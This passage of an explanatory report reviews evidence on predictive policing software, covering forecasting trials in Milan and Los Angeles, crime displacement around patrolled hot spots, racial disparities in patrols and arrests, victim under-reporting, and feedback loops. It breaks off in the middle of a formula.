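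The strongest evidence for forecasting comes from Milan, but it concerns a different kind of tool. In January 2008, the city's Polizia began using KeyCrime, software that looks for patterns in commercial robberies and forecasts where and when a group of robbers is likely to strike next. The Carabinieri, a military police force that also patrols the city, did not use it. The two forces rotate between three sectors of Milan roughly every six hours, so chance largely determines which force handles a robbery.

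Mastrobuoni used this rotation as a natural experiment. For the first robbery in a series, when the software had no earlier robberies to use, the two forces had similar success rates. Later robberies in a series were eight percentage points more likely to be solved if they happened in a Polizia sector, a large difference given that police solved only 14% of robberies overall. The Polizia also had no advantage before the software had processed the latest robbery, usually about a day after it happened. This makes it much less likely that the Polizia were better at solving robberies regardless of the software.

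Solving robberies is different from preventing them, although arresting repeat robbers should prevent some. Mastrobuoni also found that Milan's rising bank robbery rate reversed sharply compared with other large Italian cities at about the time the software arrived. This is weaker evidence, because it comes from one city and something else may have changed. Mastrobuoni argues that the software was unlikely to have been part of a wider reform, because a single officer, Mario Venturi, developed it in his spare time.

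The method also depends on conditions that may not hold for burglary or theft from cars. Only about 13 groups of robbers were active in Milan in an average month, and they tended to return to the same kinds of business, in the same neighbourhood, at the same time of day. Of the robbers whom police could link to further crimes, 60% struck again within a week. Forecasting the crimes of a few persistent groups is easier than forecasting every car theft in a city, and it relies on information about offenders that place-based systems leave out.

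### Why patrol records could not settle the question

Outside a trial, comparing crime with the time officers spend in the boxes gives only weak evidence of whether the patrols work, because many other things affect crime. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) made this comparison for PredPol, which the department was by then using only for vehicle crime. Officers recorded 28,264 hours in PredPol boxes in 2018, 41% more than in 2017, and vehicle crime fell by 3%. The Inspector General warned against drawing strong conclusions from these figures.

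The recorded hours were unreliable. Much of the time seemed to come from vehicles that were out of service or from officers driving through or past a location. The problem was clearest in Operation LASER, a separate programme that sent officers to zones with violent crime. Parked, unstaffed cars accounted for 51% of its hours in 2018. In three of the city's areas, the programme's zones included a police building, so time that cars spent parked there counted as crime prevention. Those cars may have contributed up to a third of the programme's total hours.

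The LASER data show that such comparisons can mislead. In the first quarter of 2018, patrol time was 23% higher than a year earlier and violent crime in the zones was 2% lower. In the fourth quarter, patrol time was 17% lower than a year earlier, but violent crime was 9% lower.

The review also gives a reason to doubt the 7.4% figure, though it repeated the figure without noting that the analysts' result was not statistically significant. In the 2011 to 2013 trial, before Los Angeles fitted its police cars with location devices, officers recorded their own time in the boxes. Anyone who forgot to log out would add minutes spent elsewhere. Random mistakes tend to hide an effect rather than create one, so they don't explain the 7.4% figure, but they make its size less certain. Mohler and colleagues recommended GPS tracking for future studies. In October 2019, seven months after the review, the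 department's leaders announced changes to how they used PredPol, according to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD changing controversial program that uses data to predict where crimes will occur* (2019).

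## Does crime move when police concentrate?

Extra patrols can make one block safer while burglars move to the next. Criminologists call this displacement. Offenders can also switch to another hour, kind of target or method, but most studies look only at nearby streets, where movement is easiest to measure. Crime could instead fall on nearby streets too, an effect called diffusion of benefits. Offenders may not know where the extra patrols end, and someone who gives up on an impulsive crime may not look for another chance.

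Studies of hot spot policing more often report that crime also falls in nearby areas (diffusion) than that it moves there (displacement). But the largest experiment, in Bogotá, found signs that property crime moved to nearby streets. That matters for forecasting software because police in Los Angeles and Shreveport used such software against property crime.

### The displacement quotient

Researchers usually count crime before and during the patrols in three places: the target area, a buffer of streets around it, and a control area far enough away that the patrols should not affect it. The weighted displacement quotient combines the six counts:

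WDQ = (B₁/C₁ − B₀/C₀) / (A₁/C₁ − A₀/C₀)

A, B and C are the numbers of crimes in the target, buffer and control areas, with 0 for the period before the patrols and 1 for the period during them. Suppose crime falls from 100 to 80 in the target, rises from 200 to 210 in the buffer and stays at 1,000 in the control area. The numerator is 210/1,000 − 200/1,000 = 0.010 and the denominator is 80/1,000 − 100/1,000 = −0.020, so the quotient is −0.5. Crime displaced to the buffer offset half of the reduction in the target, so the patrols prevented 10 crimes overall instead of 20.

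A quotient of 0 means that crime in the buffer did not change relative to the control area, and −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole gain in the target. Below −1, the target and buffer together were worse off after the patrols. Positive values indicate diffusion. The quotient makes sense only if crime in the target fell relative to the control area, since otherwise there was no gain to displace.

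The quotient depends heavily on the choice of control area. If crime in the control area had fallen from 1,000 to 900, the same target and buffer counts would give a quotient of −3. Small counts also make the quotient unreliable. A count of 200 typically changes by about 20 from one period to the next by chance alone, so a rise of 10 in the buffer may not be displacement. Even if the 20 crimes prevented in the target were certain, the quotient could plausibly be anywhere from about −2.5 to +1.5, a range that covers both severe displacement and strong diffusion.

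### What studies of hot spots report

*Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) reviews 65 studies and supports the general case for hot spot policing. Of the 78 tests in those studies, 62 showed notable reductions in crime. The average effect, on a standardised scale, was 0.109 in randomised trials and 0.171 in other studies. By the formula the review applies to raw crime counts, these correspond to falls of about 18% and 27% relative to comparison areas.

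Researchers looked for displacement or diffusion in 46 of the tests, and Braga and colleagues could calculate an effect for 40. Of these, 29 favoured diffusion and 11 favoured displacement, with an average effect of 0.086 in favour of diffusion. Displacement was statistically significant only in the Philadelphia foot-patrol experiment, where the patrols still prevented more crime than they displaced.

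A study in Jersey City was designed to detect displacement around a prostitution site and a drug market. Activity fell by 45% at the first and 58% at the second, and it also fell in the surrounding blocks. Arrested offenders said in interviews that they had not moved nearby. Results can differ by type of crime. When police in Camden, New Jersey, stepped up patrols in one area for seven weeks, the displacement quotient indicated that the benefits spread to nearby areas for violent crime, burglary and drug crime, but that vehicle crime was displaced.

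The evidence for diffusion is weaker than the evidence that crime falls in the hot spots themselves. The largest diffusion effects all came from studies without random assignment, whereas the one significant case of displacement came from a randomised trial. Differences beyond sampling error also account for 99.8% of the variation in the displacement results, compared with 80% for the main results. Either nearby crime responds very differently from place to place, or many estimates are less precise than reported.

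In *Place-based interventions at scale*, the main account of the Bogotá experiment, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2019) suspect that the estimates of nearby effects in an earlier edition of the review were less precise than reported. Eight of the 13 estimates had p-values below 0.001, although the typical study had fewer than 30 treated hot spots. Their own experiment was many times larger but never reached that level of precision. The 2019 review also lists the fall in property crime in Philadelphia's predictive policing trial as statistically significant, though Ratcliffe and colleagues later published results showing that it was not.

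Most of these studies measure crime only in and immediately around the hot spots, so they do not show what happens to total crime in a city. Weisburd, Braga and colleagues noted in *Can Hot Spots Policing Reduce Crime in Urban Areas?* (2017) that no estimates existed of benefits across a wider area. In a Dallas experiment that the review covered, crime fell by 21% in the hot spots, but there was no significant difference across whole police beats. This could mean that crime moved, or that the hot spots accounted for too little of each beat's crime for the fall to show.

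### The Bogotá experiment

A new mayor of Bogotá took office in January 2016 and planned to concentrate police and city services on the worst streets. Police and researchers listed 1,919 street segments (the stretches between intersections) and randomly chose 756 for eight months of extra patrols. Commanders told officers to make at least six more visits a day, of at least 15 minutes each, and otherwise to work as usual. Devices that logged each patrol's position about every 30 seconds showed that average patrol time rose from 92 to about 169 minutes a day. The increase was more than twice the half hour a day that officers spent in a prediction box in Los Angeles.

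The city also chose 201 segments at random for street cleaning and better lighting, and 75 of these had extra patrols. It did not hire more officers, but each patrol area had about 130 segments and at most two had extra patrols, so the other streets each lost only about a minute of patrol time a day.

The direct effects were modest. Control streets averaged 0.74 reported crimes over the eight months. Extra patrols lowered that by 0.10, or 13%, and city services by 0.13, or 18%, but neither change was statistically significant. The two interventions together prevented about 100 crimes on the treated streets. The 75 streets that received both had 57% fewer crimes, but that result is statistically significant only after adjusting for the fact that these streets happened to have more crime to begin with.

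Blattman and colleagues looked for displacement by comparing streets within 250 metres of a treated segment with streets farther away. Streets near extra patrols averaged 0.017 more crimes, or about one extra crime for every 59 streets (p = 0.11). Across all 52,095 such streets, that adds up to about 870 crimes. The paper's table combines the direct and nearby effects of both patrols and city services.

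| Reported crime | Estimated citywide change | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All crime | +813 (+2%) | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property crime | +990 (+4%) | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent crime | −177 (−1%) | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault | −60 (−5%) | −176 to +56 |

Every interval includes zero, so the experiment does not prove that the programme increased crime, but it makes a citywide fall of more than 2% to 3% unlikely. The contrast between property and violent crime is suggestive but uncertain (p = 0.07). On the treated streets, extra patrols cut violent crime by about a quarter and barely changed property crime, though the fall in violent crime is not statistically significant under other ways of modelling spillovers.

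### Why size matters

The Bogotá team designed the experiment to detect spillovers as small as 0.02 standard deviations, a fiftieth of the typical variation between streets. Most of the estimated spillovers were slightly smaller than that.

A typical trial would probably miss increases this small. Suppose police patrol 30 hot spots, and each has 70 other streets within 250 metres, as in Bogotá. If each of those 2,100 streets had 0.017 extra crimes over eight months, they would have about 36 more crimes in total, on top of roughly 630. Chance alone would produce a difference about that large between two groups of 2,100 streets. At Bogotá's rate, the patrols would have prevented only three crimes in the hot spots over the same period. Displacement could therefore be 12 times the gain, and the study would probably report no evidence of it.

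The tens of thousands of streets are not independent observations. Nearly every street in the dense city centre is close to a treated one, so crime rises and falls together across whole districts. The researchers therefore repeated the random assignment thousands of times on a computer to see how often chance alone produced effects as large as the ones they measured. Without that method and the weights that correct for location, they would have reported much larger and highly significant displacement.

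The result also depends on how spillovers are modeled. When Blattman and colleagues used the number of treated streets nearby, instead of whether there were any, the estimated effect of patrols on nearby crime became slightly negative, with a p-value of 0.96. Their conclusions have shifted too. An early paper, *Pushing Crime Around the Corner?* (2017), stated that spillovers outweighed the security gains on treated streets. A report to one of the study's funders, *Hotspot interventions at scale* (2018), reported an 8% fall in homicides and sexual assaults, compared with 5% in the paper dated a month later. In the journal version, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) still estimate that property crime moved nearby, and they rule out a total reduction of more than 2%.

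### Why the findings differ

Hot spot studies probably miss some displaced crime because they measure only a small area around each hot spot. Most use buffers of one or two blocks, or about 100 to 150 metres, and a study in Peterborough, England, used 50 metres. If a thief moves to a street 200 metres away, these studies don't count crimes committed there. Some also measure nearby crime only after the extra patrols end, when offenders have less reason to stay away from the hot spot.

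The type of crime probably matters as well. Someone who steals for money still wants money after seeing a patrol car, but a fight that a patrol prevents may never happen elsewhere. The mayor's office in Bogotá estimated that 81% of the city's homicides in 2015 resulted from fights. The review includes 44 estimates for violent crime and 26 for property crime. In 27 of its 78 tests, police tried to change whatever made a place attractive to offenders, and these programmes had larger effects than extra policing alone. Forecasting software mostly directs patrols, so it is more like Bogotá in this respect.

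Differences between cities are harder to assess. Before the experiment, Bogotá's treated streets averaged only about one reported crime a year, so many were not hot spots by American standards, but the pattern was similar on the worst streets. An experiment with 384 hot spots in Medellín, Colombia, also had small direct effects and no clear benefit nearby. Car theft, however, fell both in the hot spots and around them.

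Braga and colleagues criticise the 2017 version of the Bogotá study because many treated and control streets were next to each other, and because its crime categories mixed violent and property offences and left out some thefts. The comparison by distance addresses much of the first problem. The 2019 analysis addresses part of the second by using updated police records that included burglary and shoplifting.

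The two sets of results do not strictly contradict each other. On a broader index of insecurity, Bogotá's 90% interval for nearby effects ran from an improvement of 0.110 standard deviations to a worsening of 0.124. The average improvement in the earlier edition of the review, 0.104, falls just inside that interval. The evidence gives little reason to expect patrols to move violence to nearby areas, but whether they move burglary and theft remains unclear.

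### Forecasts that change every day

Hot spot studies compare fixed places, but forecasts can send police to new places each shift. The area around today's target, where researchers look for displaced crime, may contain tomorrow's target, so a simple before-and-after count no longer works. This was less of a problem in Los Angeles, where the software's boxes hardly moved, so evidence from fixed hot spots is a reasonable guide to that software.

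The trials provide little evidence on whether crime moved. Mohler and colleagues compared the software's days with the analysts' days by counting crime across whole divisions, so their totals include any crime that moved within a division. In Philadelphia, the main results likewise combined crime in the predicted squares and their neighbours. Both methods measure the net effect over the area counted, but neither shows whether crime moved within it.

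Moving patrols around could make displacement less likely, because offenders cannot learn which streets to avoid. But patrols that follow crime may arrive after it has moved.

Hao, Mily and colleagues (2026), in *Crime hotspot dynamics in residential burglary models with police response*, studied this possibility mathematically. Their simulated burglars wander between houses and favour attractive ones. Each burglary makes the house and its neighbours more attractive for a while, as in the near-repeat pattern. Police also move from place to place, towards a crime signal H that lags behind the actual rate of burglary S:

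dH/dt = (S − H) / τ

The delay, τ, determines how slowly the signal catches up. With a short delay, police keep crime steady and evenly spread. With a longer one, they suppress a hot spot just as another forms elsewhere, and crime rises and falls in cycles. With a very long delay, the hot spots move erratically. In the case that Hao and colleagues examined most closely, cycles began when the delay was about 2.5 times as long as a burglary's effect on its surroundings lasted. If that effect lasted two weeks, the threshold would be about five weeks.

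In this equation, H is a weighted average of past crime. A system that gives old crimes a lot of weight therefore responds slowly, even if new reports arrive every hour, as they did in Los Angeles.

However, fixed patrols did worse in the model than patrols that moved. With the same number of police, average crime was 1.20 in the model's units when patrols stayed where the original hot spots had been, 1.03 when they followed delayed data, and 0.92 when they had perfect, instant information. Fixed patrols left hot spots in the places they did not cover. More police lowered average crime but did not stop the fluctuations.

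None of this is evidence that real burglars behave this way. Hao and colleagues motivated the model with Chicago maps from 2025, on which burglary hot spots shifted from one quarter to the next, but they did not test its predictions against those maps. The model also assumes displacement, since a simulated burglar who does not strike at one house moves on to a neighbouring one.

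## Who is policed more because of the forecasts?

In most of the 38 American jurisdictions that The Markup (2021) examined with Gizmodo, PredPol's software placed its boxes disproportionately in neighbourhoods with more Black, Latino and low-income residents. It is less clear whether the boxes changed whom police arrested. In a randomised comparison in Los Angeles, the racial make-up of arrests was about the same whether the software or an analyst had chosen the boxes. A later study of another large jurisdiction found that boxes affected arrests of Black and white people differently, but the result is based on few arrests. Nobody has established whether patrols were out of proportion to crime, because that would require counting the crimes that victims never reported.

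### Three measures of disparity

People who call predictive policing unfair may mean different things. Some object to exposure, because the software flags one group's neighbourhoods more often than other groups'. Some object to enforcement, because officers stop or arrest members of that group more often. Others object to a lack of proportionality, and argue that police spend more time in a neighbourhood than its crime level justifies.

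An invented example shows how the answers can differ. Northside and Southside each have 10,000 residents, mostly Black in Northside and mostly white in Southside. Over a year, residents report 200 burglaries in Northside and 100 in Southside. The software sends officers on 2,000 visits to Northside, where they make 40 arrests, and on 1,000 visits to Southside, where they make 10. But the reports cover 80% of the burglaries in Northside and only 40% of those in Southside, so each neighbourhood had 250 burglaries.

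| Measure | Northside | Southside | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits per 100 residents | 20 | 10 | No |
| Arrests per 100 visits | 2 | 1 | No |
| Visits per reported burglary | 10 | 10 | Yes |
| Visits per actual burglary | 8 | 4 | No |

The developer can truthfully say that patrols matched reported crime exactly, while a critic can point out that Northside had twice as many visits per actual burglary as Southside. If the reporting rates were reversed, Northside would have had 500 burglaries and Southside 125, and Northside would have received half as many visits per actual burglary as Southside. Northside residents might then complain of too little protection.

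An evaluator could also compare the software with the analyst it replaced. But if the analyst would have sent officers on the same 2,000 and 1,000 visits, the comparison would show no difference, even if the split was unfair.

### Where PredPol's boxes fell

The Markup's analysis is the largest study of exposure. Its reporters counted how many of the 5.9 million leaked predictions fell in each census block group, an area of 600 to 3,000 people. In each jurisdiction, they identified the 5% of block groups with the most predictions and the 5% with the fewest. The table shows the number of jurisdictions, out of 38, where each demographic group made up a larger share of the population in those areas than in the jurisdiction as a whole.

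| Group | Higher share in the most-targeted areas | Higher share in the least-targeted areas |
|---|---|---|
| Black residents | 25 | 6 |
| Latino residents | 21 | 7 |
| White residents | 8 | 28 |

The Markup found that the most-targeted areas had a higher share of Black or Latino residents in 32 jurisdictions, or 84%. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the count appears to include every jurisdiction where the share of either group was higher. If each group had an independent 50% chance of a higher share, that would happen in 75% of jurisdictions by chance. The figures for white residents are better evidence. Their share was lower in the most-targeted areas in 28 jurisdictions and higher in 8, while chance would give about 19 of each.

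Households earning less than $45,000 a year also made up a larger share of the most-targeted areas in 27 jurisdictions. In 22 jurisdictions, more than three-quarters of public housing sites were in block groups with more predictions than the median.

These tendencies have many exceptions. The median correlation between a block group's predictions and its white share was −0.26, and the median correlation with its Black share was 0.16, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Block groups are much larger than prediction boxes, so these figures may understate the pattern. The reporters also examined individual blocks inside 46 majority-white block groups whose populations had been stable since 2010. In 36 of those block groups, predictions fell most often on blocks with more Black or Latino residents.

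In ten jurisdictions the usual pattern did not appear. In Farmers Branch, Texas, many predictions were for car parks at shopping centres and sports fields in wealthier, whiter areas. The analysis used census data to count those predictions towards nearby residents, but the people officers meet in a shopping centre car park may live elsewhere.

The software predicted 12,187 assaults or vehicle burglaries in nearly two years, about 19 a day, in one block group in Jacksonville, Texas. The block group had 1,810 residents, at least 62% of them Black or Latino. The company said the department had generated extra predictions by setting up too many shifts.

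Brian MacDonald, the company's chief executive, replied that the software had no information about who lived in an area. If some areas received more boxes, he said, it was because people there "were reporting crimes at a higher rate". The Markup did not test whether the number of predictions was proportional to the number of reported crimes, so its analysis cannot show whether he was right. It did find that the most-targeted areas had more arrests per resident in all 11 departments that supplied detailed arrest records, but arrests depend on where police already spend their time.

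MacDonald's defence also holds only if the software relies on crimes that victims report. The company says it advises police not to forecast drug offences, but it made nearly 9,600 drug-related predictions for Piscataway, New Jersey, where police arrested Black people for cannabis possession at twice the rate of white people. A 2016 simulation with drug records from Oakland, California, had already shown how such data could send patrols to Black and Latino neighbourhoods.

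The predictions may also have had little effect on patrols. Plainfield's records, which may be incomplete, show officers responding to fewer than 2% of the predictions, and The Markup found no strong correlation between weekly predictions and arrests in any department where it could check. Plainfield police used force nearly twice as often per resident in the most-targeted areas as in the city overall. If officers acted on so few forecasts, the forecasts are unlikely to explain much of that difference. Similar figures from other cities don't show that forecasts caused the difference there either, because police may already have used more force in the areas the software flagged.

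PredPol knew that its method could expose some groups to more policing than others. The Markup describes a 2018 study, led by one of the company's founders, which estimated that the software would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents, and Black residents 1.5 to 2.5 times as much. The researchers found a way to reduce the gap, but it made the forecasts somewhat less accurate. MacDonald said the company had not adopted it because it would "reduce the protection provided to vulnerable neighborhoods with the highest victimization rates". That is a reasonable worry if the patrols prevent crime, but the field trials gave little evidence that PredPol's patrols prevented more crime than patrols planned by an analyst.

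### Whom police arrested in Los Angeles

*Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) examines arrests from the Los Angeles trials. Officers had not known whether the software or an analyst had chosen each day's boxes, so the paper could compare the race of people arrested on the two kinds of day. The percentages below come from adding up the three divisions in its tables, which scale North Hollywood's figures to an equal number of days.

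| | Analyst days | Software days |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests in the three divisions | 5,470 | 5,325 |
| Black / Latino / white | 41% / 45% / 14% | 41% / 46% / 13% |
| Arrests inside the boxes | 169 | 326 |
| Black / Latino / white | 49% / 40% / 12% | 56% / 34% / 10% |

The racial make-up of arrests did not differ significantly, either across the divisions (p = 0.70) or inside the boxes (p = 0.40). The division-wide result is fairly precise because it covers thousands of arrests. The comparison inside the boxes is much weaker because it covers so few. The Black share of arrests was seven percentage points higher in the software's boxes, but the trial could not distinguish a real difference of that size from chance.

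Arrests inside the boxes nearly doubled on days when the software chose them, although total arrests in the divisions did not rise. The software seems to have concentrated arrests on particular blocks, where the number of Black people arrested rose from 82 to 182. Brantingham and colleagues argue that a more accurate forecast should lead to more arrests in the boxes, since the software's boxes also had more crime. Arrests per reported crime were about the same in North Hollywood and Southwest, and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in Foothill. But these ratios include all types of crime, even those that officers often discover themselves. An officer who finds drugs on someone may add both a crime and an arrest to the data, so the ratio can stay steady while enforcement increases.

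The pooled test could also hide a change in one division. In Southwest, arrests of white people fell by a third, from 110 on analyst days to 73 on software days, while arrests of Black people fell by only 4%. Southwest's figures alone give a p-value of about 0.05 for a difference in the racial make-up of arrests, but with three divisions to look through, that could well be chance.

The bigger limitation is that the trial compared two ways of choosing boxes. The same officers patrolled both sets, and both the software and the analysts worked from police records. If officers were more likely to arrest a Black person than a white person for the same conduct, they probably did so on both software days and analyst days, and the percentages would still match. The trial had no days without boxes, so it also can't show whether sending officers to boxes at all changed whom they arrested. Brantingham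 and colleagues, two of whom co-founded PredPol, acknowledge that their analysis doesn't show whether the arrests were biased.

The study supports the narrow conclusion that replacing an analyst with this software to forecast burglary and vehicle crime did not noticeably change the racial mix of arrests across a police division. It does not show that either method was fair.

### What changed when police stopped receiving some boxes

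To measure how a box affects the people around it, researchers need to compare it with similar places that were not sent to police as boxes. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, found such places in an unnamed American jurisdiction of more than a million people that used PredPol. Until 20 November 2019, the software chose 24 boxes per district for each day shift, using records of aggravated assault, robbery, car theft, theft from cars and gunfire. The police then added residential and commercial burglary to the list, which changed some of the boxes. PredPol kept calculating boxes from the original list but stopped sending them to officers.

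Jabri could therefore compare the old formula's boxes before the change, when officers received them, with its boxes afterwards, when officers did not. In simplified form, her model for each box and shift is:

crimes = β × (old-formula box, sent to officers) + δ × (old-formula box) + ξ × (new-formula box, sent to officers) + controls

Places on the old list have more crime than other places whether or not police go there, and the δ term accounts for this difference. The ξ term accounts for the boxes that officers received after the change, some of which were on both lists. β is then the effect of sending a box to officers. The controls include each box's recent crime history, its usual level of crime and anything that affected a whole district on a given day, such as the season. The recent crime history matters because boxes that dropped off the delivered list had probably seen fewer burglaries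 than those that stayed.

Sending a box to officers lowered serious property and violent crime by 2.9 incidents per 1,000 box-shifts (one box for one shift), or about 30% of the average of 9.3, but the 95% interval runs from almost zero to about 5.8. Crime also fell when Jabri included the eight surrounding boxes, so she found no sign that it had moved into them. A separate comparison of boxes just above and just below the software's estimated cut-off gave a larger reduction. Recorded traffic incidents rose by 0.8 per 1,000 box-shifts, though this was only marginally significant. Officers find most recorded traffic offences themselves, so more police activity would produce such an increase.

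Jabri estimated how many people of each race police would have arrested if they had not received the box, and divided the change in arrests by that number. The table shows arrests for robbery and aggravated assault per 1,000 box-shifts.

| Area and group | Expected without the box | Change | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box only, white | 0.41 | −0.34 | −82% |
| Box only, Black | 0.99 | −0.08 | −8% |
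| Box and surroundings, white | 0.94 | −0.64 | −68% |
| Box and surroundings, Black | 1.95 | +0.47 | +24% |

The gap between Black and white arrests was marginally significant inside the box (p = 0.085) and significant when the surrounding area was included (p = 0.019). This gap came mainly from fewer arrests of white people, since neither change for Black people was statistically significant. Arrests in traffic incidents also disproportionately affected Black people (p = 0.047), in this case because arrests of Black people rose. For burglary and car theft, arrests fell for both groups, and the difference between them was not significant.

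Jabri sees this as consistent with officers enforcing the law more unequally inside a box. The traffic result fits that explanation best, because officers have wide discretion over whom to stop. For violent crime, patrols may instead have deterred more of the offences for which police would have arrested white people, without any change in how officers treated those they met. Arrest records alone can't distinguish between the two explanations.

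The figures also warrant caution. Police made fewer than three arrests for violent crime per 1,000 box-shifts in any group, so a few cases could change the percentages. None of Jabri's four comparisons between Black and white arrests would remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests. The jurisdiction did not track its police cars, so she could not confirm how long officers spent in the boxes. Her cut-off check covered crime but not arrests by race.

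Even so, her design measures the effect of having a box at all, which the Los Angeles trial could not, because it compares places with and without one. The two results are compatible, since software and analysts could produce the same mix of arrests while both kinds of box affected Black and white people unequally.

### When victims do not report crime equally

Developers often respond to criticism by saying that their software uses only crimes reported by victims. Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2021), in *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems*, tested whether that answers the criticism. They used a 2014 survey in which about 10,000 residents of Bogotá said whether they had been victims of crime and whether they had told the police. Reporting rates in the city's 19 districts ranged from 13% to 33%.

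The researchers simulated six years of crime at rates estimated from the survey, then removed the share that would have gone unreported in each district. They fitted one forecasting model, of the same family as PredPol's, to all the crimes and another to only the reported ones. On each of 189 days, both models picked the 50 one-square-kilometre cells with the highest predicted crime. The model fitted to all the crimes chose about the right number of hot spots in every district.

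When the model used only reported crimes, it selected too few hot spots in some districts and too many in others. Usaquén, where victims reported 13% of crimes, received only 20% of the hot spots it should have had. Kennedy, where they reported 28%, received 126%, or about three cells too many each day. A cell in the low-reporting district of Rafael Uribe Uribe needed 2.7 times as much actual crime as one in Kennedy before the model selected it. A simple moving average made similar errors, so they come more from the data than from the choice of model.

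Dividing each district's forecast by its reporting rate brought the number of hot spots in each district closer to the truth, but it often picked the wrong cells. Suppose two cells in Usaquén each have 23 crimes. On average victims would report three in each, but by chance they might report one in the first cell and five in the second. Dividing by the district's 13% reporting rate gives estimates of 8 and 38 crimes. Only a reporting rate for each cell would solve this, and no survey is large enough to supply one. Victim surveys also usually record where people live rather than where the crime happened.

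The errors did not follow class lines. The model under-predicted crime in Usaquén, one of Bogotá's wealthiest districts, but the districts where it predicted too many hot spots ranged from middle class to working class. American evidence is mixed too. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study in which victims reported 44% of assaults by one Black person on another, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings. Even without arrest data, forecasts could send too many patrols to any Black neighbourhoods where victims report more crime, and too few to any where they report less. In a Baltimore simulation by Semsar and colleagues, forecasts sometimes led to over-policing of white neighbourhoods.

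This weakens MacDonald's defence, because a higher rate of reports need not mean more crime. Officers also do not record every complaint. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) cites research in Kensington in which police tended to accept complaints from middle-class residents and reject those from the white working class.

Akpinar and colleagues simulated only one city, with cells more than 40 times the area of a prediction box, and their simulated patrols had no effect on crime or reporting. The exact figures will not apply to other cities, but the mechanism should operate wherever reporting rates differ enough between districts. It is hard to detect in real records. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting profile with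 those of similar areas, but cautions that an unusual profile does not show how much crime is missing.

### Harms that arrest counts miss

Most encounters with police do not end in arrest. Brantingham and colleagues cite figures showing that the Los Angeles police had about 1.5 million contacts with the public a year, of which about 24,000, or 1.6%, were arrests. They think it unlikely that the software increased stops without also increasing arrests, but they had no data on stops to check. The Markup found that police in Salisbury, Maryland, a PredPol customer, stopped Black people at twice the rate of white people and were almost three times as likely to search them during a stop. Those figures describe policing in the city generally and do not isolate the effect of the software.

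Stops can do harm by themselves. A 2019 study cited by The Markup found that Operation Impact, a New York programme that sent extra police to selected hot spots, lowered the educational performance of Black boys from those neighbourhoods. Another study that year found that the more often police stopped young boys, the more likely the boys were to report delinquent behaviour 6, 12 and 18 months later.

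Patrols do not have to rely on stops, however. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (Fitzpatrick, Gorr and Neill, 2020) reports a 12-month test of forecasts in Pittsburgh, where police policy told officers to talk to residents and avoid aggressive enforcement. Officers made only four arrests during more than 24,000 patrols and the half hour after each. The treated hot spots had 24 fewer serious violent crimes than the untreated ones, a reduction of 25%, and 25 fewer Black and other non-white victims, a reduction of 40%. Measuring only exposure to police would count these patrols as a burden on the neighbourhoods that received them and leave out the reduction in crime.

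Half of Pittsburgh's hot spots were long-lasting ones chosen by a one-year count of crimes. In tests on past records, that count had beaten nine other methods, including two from the ETAS family, at predicting violence in the small part of the city that police could patrol. The other half were temporary flare-ups predicted by a neural network. Over the year, the temporary hot spots covered 9% of the city and the long-lasting ones 1.8%. Using both spread patrols more widely, but patrols of the temporary hot spots prevented only 5 of the 24 crimes. Fitzpatrick and colleagues reported arrests rather than stops, and they say researchers still need to study other harms from more frequent police contact.

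One such harm is that people may stop calling the police. Akpinar and colleagues cite a study of Milwaukee in which residents, particularly in Black neighbourhoods, were far less likely to report crime after news broke of police violence against an unarmed Black man. They also cite national survey research in which people were less likely to report crimes if police had approached them before, and this effect was stronger among African Americans and poorer people. Neither study involved forecasting software. But if patrols directed by forecasts had the same effect, victims would lose help they need, and reported crime in a neighbourhood could fall while actual crime stayed the same.

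## Do the forecasts feed on their own results?

They can, if the software learns from crimes that officers discover themselves. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, and those records then lead the software to send more patrols there. In *Bias in algorithms* (2022), the European Union's Fundamental Rights Agency calls such a feedback loop "runaway" when police keep returning to the same neighbourhoods whatever the true crime rate. Computer scientists have proved that this happens in a simple model, and simulations with data from Oakland and Baltimore have produced milder versions. In a deployed system, researchers have measured only half of the loop, the effect of patrols on recorded crime, and found that patrols lowered it more than they raised it.

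### One officer, two neighbourhoods and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) models an imaginary police district with one officer and two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for every recorded crime in A and a black ball for every one in B. Each day, a ball is drawn at random and put back, and its colour determines where the officer goes. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of the same colour is added to the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the forecast of A's share of crime and the chance that A gets the next visit.

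In this simplified model, nobody reports crimes, so the only records come from the officer. The officer finds crimes at the true local rate and treats everyone fairly.

Suppose that 10% of visits to either neighbourhood turn up a crime, but the urn starts with 60 red balls for A and 40 black ones for B. Over the next 1,000 days the officer makes about 600 visits to A and 400 to B, and finds about 60 crimes in A and 40 in B. Adding a ball for each crime brings the urn to about 120 red balls and 80 black ones, which is still 60:40. The new records seem to confirm that A has more crime, although the two rates are identical.

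In any one run, chance moves the share up or down before it settles. Ensign and colleagues use a known theorem about urns to show that the final share is a random draw from a beta distribution, whose shape depends only on the starting balls. If the urn starts with 60 and 40 balls, the final share averages 60%, with a standard deviation of about five percentage points. If it starts with 6 and 4, the average is the same, but A could plausibly end up with anything from 30% to 86% of visits. Collecting more data does not reveal that the rates are equal, though it eventually would have if the officer had chosen neighbourhoods by tossing a coin.

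With unequal rates the error grows. If the urn holds n_A red and n_B black balls, and visits turn up crimes at rates λ_A and λ_B, the probability that the next ball added is red is

n_A λ_A / (n_A λ_A + n_B λ_B)

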